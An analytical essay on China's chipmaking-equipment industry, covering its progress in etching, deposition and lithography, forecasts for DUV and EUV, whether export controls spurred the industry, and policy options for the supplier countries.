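Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, ranked fifth in the world by sales in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). It makes etching, deposition and cleaning tools. AMEC specialises in etching, and its founders included engineers who had worked at Lam Research and Applied Materials. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) makes lithography machines. SiCarrier, a newer company with money from the Shenzhen government and close ties to Huawei, showed about 30 tools at a trade fair in 2025. *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an article in American Affairs, reports that nobody has verified SiCarrier's claims about its sales and customers.

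Announcements about Chinese tools often don't make clear what stage a tool has reached. A prototype has not yet made chips in a factory. A tool on trial is running in a factory while the chipmaker tests it. Chipmakers buy a tool repeatedly and use it for chips they sell only once it is in volume production.

| Equipment | Main Chinese makers | Stage in late 2026 | Share of Chinese purchases, 2025 | Share of world sales, 2024 |
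|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | Naura, AMEC | Volume production | Over 40% | 11% (dry etching) |
| Deposition | Naura, Piotech, AMEC | Volume production, but little of the most precise type | Over 40% | 7% |
| Cleaning | ACM Research, Naura | Volume production | No figure | No separate figure |
| Polishing | Hwatsing | Volume production | No figure | About 11% (2023) |
| Inspection and measurement | Several, including SiCarrier | Simpler tools in production; high-end tools mostly foreign | 25% | No figure |
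| DUV lithography without immersion | SMEE | In production, with few sales | 18% for all lithography | Negligible for all lithography |
| Immersion DUV lithography | Aishengna | On trial | Included above | Included above |
| EUV lithography | Group led by Huawei | Prototype | None | None |

China's semiconductor industry association, as reported by Tom's Hardware, put the domestic share of all Chinese equipment purchases at 35 per cent in 2025, up from about 10 per cent three years earlier. TrendForce's *Three Chinese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly Enter Global Top 20* (2026) cites analysts who put it lower, at 20 to 30 per cent. Another Tom's Hardware article gives 35 per cent as the domestic share of equipment already in use, up from 25 per cent in 2024. That is hard to believe, because factories keep their machines for years and the total stock could not change so quickly.

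CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, calculated the world shares from revenue that toolmakers report to a research firm. The data leave out tools that a conglomerate builds for its own use, so they may miss some of what Huawei's partners make.

Chinese tools are strongest for chips at 28 nanometres and above, though Chinese etching tools may also be close to the frontier. China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) says that production lines for 5-nanometre chips reportedly use AMEC's etchers. But CSET found that in 2024 Chinese firms had less than 1 per cent of the world market in atomic layer deposition, which builds up the thinnest films and matters most for advanced chips.

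Even with a domestic equipment share of 35 per cent, a Chinese chip factory cannot run without foreign machines for the other steps.

### How far lithography has got

In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was making immersion DUV machines. The next day, Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* identified the company as Aishengna. The company had absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to SiCarrier. It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

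Five machines is a small number to call "mass production", given that ASML installs roughly 130 immersion systems in a typical year. Aishengna's machine can reportedly print 28-nanometre chips in single exposures and 7-nanometre chips in several. But the company has not published how many wafers the machine can process in an hour or how accurately it aligns one layer with the next. The Financial Times compared an earlier version, which SMIC began testing in 2025, with a machine that ASML introduced in 2008.

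Reports also differ on whether the first five have left the factory. Potkin wrote on 28 July that chipmakers were due to receive them later in the year. Two days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered them. On either account, they still had to pass tests on a production line.

Many of the critical parts come from Japan, and supplier delays limited output in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports SMEE's claim that more than 90 per cent of the key components in its wafer-printing machines are Chinese. But the claim probably concerns simpler equipment than Aishengna's, because SMEE's most advanced machine on sale is a 90-nanometre model without immersion. The percentage of local components is also a poor measure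 of dependence, because one missing lens can stop a machine.

China is much further from making its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet printed a wafer. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up showed a separate 15-watt EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts that source three to five years from mass production. ASML's sources deliver about 600 watts. More power lets a machine expose more wafers an hour, so a source that works in a laboratory may still be too weak for a factory.

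China would need more than a working scanner. *Innovation under Pressure* lists other requirements, including EUV resists and the electron-beam machines that write the patterned masks. The leading makers of those machines are an Intel subsidiary and a Japanese company, and no Chinese firm is known to have an equivalent in production.

#### Forecasting from ASML's record

The most explicit forecast, the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, uses ASML's history as a guide. It treats China's 2025 immersion prototype as equal to ASML's 2007 technology. From 2007, ASML took eight years to produce a machine that could make 7-nanometre chips, and its customer TSMC took 11 to make them commercially. Adding those intervals to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036. A second calculation, starting from when China's industry began work on DUV, gives 2032 to 2038. The same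 two methods give 2037 to 2044 for commercial EUV production.

These dates depend on the experience of a single company, ASML. Chinese engineers can skip approaches that ASML tried and abandoned, such as using xenon instead of tin to generate EUV light. They can also take apart the ASML machines that China already owns, and AI may speed up the software and simulation work. But ASML had two advantages that China has to a lesser degree: suppliers that already led the world in optics and lasers, and rich customers willing to test unreliable machines for years.

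The forecast came out in June 2026, a month before the news about Aishengna. Five machines on trial don't refute it, because it is about large-scale production of 7-nanometre chips. If Aishengna delivers 20 machines in 2027 and SMIC uses them for such chips, the forecast's DUV dates will look too late.

### How a denial builds up the target's own industry

A denial can create a supplier, as a small change to the worked example shows. Suppose the five firms are all foreign, and the target's own firms can make the same machine at a cost of 70. While the foreign firms sell at 16.7, the target's firms sell nothing and gain no experience. If all five governments block sales, the target's firms sell 30 machines at 70 each, assuming that competition keeps their price down to their cost. If the experience then lowers their cost to 40, they sell 60. The denial first cuts the target's supply from 83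 machines to 30, but supply later recovers to 60.

Chinese toolmakers seem to have gained much of this experience in memory-chip factories. Before 2022, according to *Innovation under Pressure*, the Chinese memory maker YMTC could make American and Japanese toolmakers compete for its orders, and had little reason to risk a production line on local equipment. After the United States cut it off that year, the Chinese toolmakers AMEC and Naura supplied the equipment for many of the production steps. Their engineers could then see how their tools failed in daily use and correct the faults.

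AMEC had at least 5,000 etching chambers installed by the end of 2024. By June 2026 it had more than 8,800 chambers in use, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). The later count may include other kinds of tool, so the growth in etching alone could be smaller.

The government has added to this demand. Since late 2025 it has reportedly expected chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese firms. Tom's Hardware describes this as a mandate, but *Innovation under Pressure* calls it unofficial and probably unwritten guidance. Officials usually reject plans that fall short, but they make allowances for advanced chips, where suitable Chinese tools may not exist.

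The third phase of China's main state chip investment fund has about $47 billion, with lithography among its priorities, but officials have been slow to spend it after corruption scandals in earlier phases. China has more than 180 companies working on equipment for processing wafers. In an article that TrendForce summarises, leading figures in the industry called the industry "small, fragmented and weak" and asked for a national effort to build a Chinese ASML. Aishengna, formed by a merger of teams, may be an early result.

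Hired engineers have given China knowledge it could not easily buy. One leader of China's work on EUV light sources worked at ASML from 2015 to 2021, and people involved in the Shenzhen prototype said it would have been nearly impossible without former ASML staff. Export controls are poorly suited to stopping this. ASML can restrict who works on EUV, but privacy law limits how far it can track people who leave, and it can do little to enforce their contracts once they are in China.

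### Did the controls cause the growth?

China wanted its own equipment industry long before the October 2022 export controls. It founded SMEE in 2002 as part of a state technology programme, and launched its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015. A Beijing investment company bought Mattson, an American toolmaker, in 2016. One can reasonably argue that these investments would have produced the recent growth even without the controls.

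The timing suggests that the controls mattered as well. Seven years after Made in China 2025 began, Chinese firms had only about a tenth of their home market, and three years later they had roughly a third. CSET found that China's share of the world market for polishing tools rose from 1.5 per cent in 2022 to almost 11 per cent in 2023. *Innovation under Pressure* argues that without the controls, Chinese factories would have remained reluctant to use inferior local tools.

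World market share can be misleading, though, because Chinese factories were buying equipment at a record rate in 2023 and 2024, partly to get ahead of further controls. Naura's share of the world market would have risen with China's even if its share of Chinese orders had stayed the same. Domestic market share avoids this problem, but it doesn't show whether a factory bought Chinese tools because it lost access to American ones or because an official told it to.

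Comparing YMTC with CXMT, another Chinese memory maker, is a better way to separate the effect of export controls from that of Chinese policy. The government wanted both companies to buy Chinese equipment, but YMTC lost access to American tools in 2022 and CXMT only in January 2025. YMTC's purchases of Chinese tools should therefore have risen well before CXMT's if the controls were the main cause, and at about the same time if policy was. More than half the tools in YMTC's third factory are reportedly Chinese, but a test would need figures for both companies in every year since about 2020. It would also have to allow for differences between their products and for the chance that CXMT expected the controls and changed suppliers early.

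A similar test could compare types of tool. If the controls caused Chinese firms' gains, those gains should be largest where the United States stopped sales and smaller where factories could still buy freely. Gains in simple test equipment suggest that the controls do not explain everything. Chinese firms held 69 per cent of the world market for testers of the simplest chips in 2024, up 24 percentage points in five years, and CSET attributes such gains to relatively low technical barriers.

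#### What the controls still cost China

CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* points out that China's most advanced chips still depend on foreign lithography. TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips in 2018 and now makes 2-nanometre ones. SMIC relies on repeated exposures, which take longer and create more chances for error.

The result is a low yield, meaning few of the chips on each wafer work. *Innovation under Pressure* reports that SMIC gets fewer than ten good chips from a wafer with room for about 60 of Huawei's Ascend AI processors. Elsewhere the article uses an analyst's assumption of 30 good chips per wafer, so nobody outside the companies seems to know the figure well. The difference matters because going from ten to 30 would triple output without new machines.

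Factories also struggle to maintain the equipment they already have. Some use independent engineers and grey-market parts to keep older ASML machines running, according to Tom's Hardware.

The controls have probably sped up Chinese production of etching and deposition tools and held back Chinese production of advanced chips. Critics who point to Naura's sales and supporters who point to SMIC's yields are mostly looking at different steps in chip production. The controls were worthwhile if the benefit of the delay now outweighs the harm of facing a stronger Chinese equipment industry in the 2030s.

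### Why the Soviet Union struggled to absorb technology

*Hard Then, Harder Now* blames the Soviet economic system for industry's failure to build on much of the Western equipment it obtained. Factory managers had to meet output quotas, and installing an unfamiliar process could mean missing them. Industries had few direct links with one another, so a plant that wanted to copy a foreign machine had trouble finding suppliers for the parts. By the time Soviet engineers had reproduced a Western production line, Western firms had usually moved on to newer technology.

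Soviet managers could also be reluctant to work without foreign instructions. At one chemical plant, they made the British exporter rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands, the direction to turn and the number of turns.

Chinese companies face different incentives from Soviet ones. They compete for customers, raise money on stock markets and, until recently, bought from the same suppliers as everyone else. China went from importing technology to accounting for about 80 per cent of the world's exports of solar cells and a similar share of its lithium-ion batteries. Its toolmakers could recruit people who had spent years in American and European firms, whereas the KGB mainly collected documents and hardware. China also bought a whole company, Mattson, which is the world's leading supplier of the tools that strip used resist from wafers.

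Solar cells are an imperfect guide to lithography. ASML depends on about 5,100 suppliers, and an EUV machine has more than 100,000 components. In lithography, China has had some of the same trouble as the Soviet Union. SMEE planned to finish a 28-nanometre immersion machine in 2022, but no such machine reached SMIC until 2025, when ASML was several generations ahead. Chinese chipmakers also avoided local lithography machines because an unreliable one would reduce their output, much as Soviet managers avoided new processes. One Chinese executive said in 2023 that no chipmaker had "ever dared to activate such a machine".

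Export controls are weakening chipmakers' objection that Chinese machines are worse than ASML's. A chipmaker that can buy from ASML has good reason to refuse a worse machine, but if ASML isn't allowed to supply it, its only alternative is to go without.

### China as an exporter of chip equipment

So far, Chinese toolmakers sell mainly at home. AMEC also operates in South Korea and wants to be among the world's leading equipment companies by 2035. It says more than 220 production lines worldwide use its equipment, but that total does not show how many are outside China.

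Chinese toolmakers' sales to advanced chipmakers abroad can be fragile. According to reports in 2025, TSMC had stopped using Chinese tools in its 2-nanometre factories. If American pressure can keep Chinese equipment out of Taiwan, the toolmakers may look instead to countries that want a first factory for older chips and care more about price than performance.

Export control officials would be most concerned about sales to countries under Western restrictions, such as Russia and Iran. Most weapons don't need 7-nanometre chips. A production line for 90-nanometre chips could be useful to these countries, and SMEE makes a lithography machine of that class which has found few customers in China. Naura and AMEC could provide much of the etching and deposition equipment. China, which is outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, would then be one of the suppliers in this market.

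This is a prediction about what China could do, and there are reasons to think it will happen slowly. For years, Chinese factories will want every immersion machine Aishengna can make. Naura has orders into 2027. A factory also needs experienced engineers, steady supplies of chemicals and someone to repair the machines, which a sanctioned country might find harder to get than the equipment. Chinese tools that contain American-designed chips may also fall under the foreign direct product rule, although a Chinese company already on a blacklist has less to fear from breaking it.

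Once those shortages ease, China could sell to buyers that the United States refuses, as it did with armed drones. Each sale of chip equipment would help the buyer produce its own components, so the effect could last longer than that of a drone sale.

### What the suppliers can do once the target supplies itself

#### Control only what China cannot make

Members could concentrate controls on the tools where China is furthest behind, chiefly EUV and advanced immersion lithography, atomic layer deposition and high-end inspection. This would apply the usual foreign availability test but also count the target country's own industry. The MATCH Act would apply a version of this test, with a threshold of 75 per cent of demand.

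It is hard to tell from sales how much chip equipment China can make. Chinese firms won just over 40 per cent of domestic orders for etching tools in 2025, well short of 75 per cent. That share may understate what they could supply, because some factories that bought American etchers might have managed with Naura's. It could also overstate it, if officials make factories buy tools that don't work well. Trials on real production lines would be better evidence, but Chinese companies have good reason to keep those results secret.

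#### Relax controls where China is catching up

*Innovation under Pressure* argues that loosening the controls is the only way the United States can now hold back Chinese toolmakers. Chinese factories would then return to better foreign tools, and Naura and AMEC would lose the orders that pay for their research. There is some evidence that factories would buy more foreign tools if they could. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs import record volumes of US chipmaking equipment* describes record imports of American-branded tools through Singapore and Malaysia in 2025, when the leading Chinese toolmakers also had record sales.

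In the worked example, foreign firms selling at 16.7 would take back the whole market from domestic firms with a cost of 40, but not from domestic firms with a cost of 10. Relaxing controls therefore works only if governments do it before domestic costs fall too far. China can also keep foreign firms from retaking the market by reserving orders for its own firms, as the 50 per cent guidance does. Chinese chipmakers have seen Washington change its rules often enough to want a local supplier in reserve, even an inferior one.

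Relaxing the controls would also give China better tools immediately, while it might only slow China's own toolmaking later. This is a poor trade for equipment China needs to produce more advanced chips. Relaxation makes more sense for tools that Chinese firms already make well, because controlling those tools costs American firms revenue and delays China little. Applied Materials expected the controls to cost it $600–710 million in Chinese sales this financial year.

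#### Withhold parts and materials from Chinese toolmakers

Many of Aishengna's critical parts come from Japan, so the Japanese government might be able to stop most of its production. China also depends on foreign suppliers for resist. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, reports that Chinese suppliers have less than 1 per cent of the market for the type used in immersion lithography. A factory can run a machine it already owns for years, but it uses up resist every day, so cutting off resist would affect existing production as well as new factories.

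That makes withholding resist powerful but risky. Japan pushed back when the United States asked it to extend controls to chemicals, a major Japanese export. China would probably treat a ban as an attack on its whole chip industry, including factories that make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, and Japan depends on Chinese rare earths. Chinese firms would start stockpiling as soon as they expected a ban, but resist deteriorates, so they could not store enough for many years.

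Controls on parts for lithography machines are narrower and easier to justify. They would be most useful in the next few years, while Aishengna is trying to go from five machines to 20. But SMEE's claim about its own machines suggests that local firms can replace many of the simpler parts.

#### Seek a regime that China could join

If Chinese equipment becomes good enough to export widely, the United States and its allies may want China's cooperation in restricting exports to other countries. A regime that included China would set conditions on sales to third countries, but could not deny China anything. For example, it could require suppliers to check that a chip factory was not working for a missile programme, and to consult before making a sale that another supplier had refused.

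Russia's admission to the Wassenaar Arrangement and China's to the Nuclear Suppliers Group are precedents for bringing a new supplier into a regime, but Russia later blocked new controls and China kept selling reactors to Pakistan.

China might want such an arrangement if it feared what a neighbour would do with the technology, or if joining gave it steadier access to foreign parts. But it has little reason to help enforce Western restrictions while it is subject to them itself. The United States and its allies would also be reluctant to tell Chinese officials which buyers they distrust and why.

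Chen reports that when the Dutch foreign minister visited Beijing in November 2026, the two governments reaffirmed the importance of their consultations on export controls. As a smaller start, such talks could cover a few buyers that both governments would rather not see develop a chip industry, and the Netherlands would not have to drop its controls on China. North Korea is perhaps the most likely candidate, because the UN sanctions against it already bind China.
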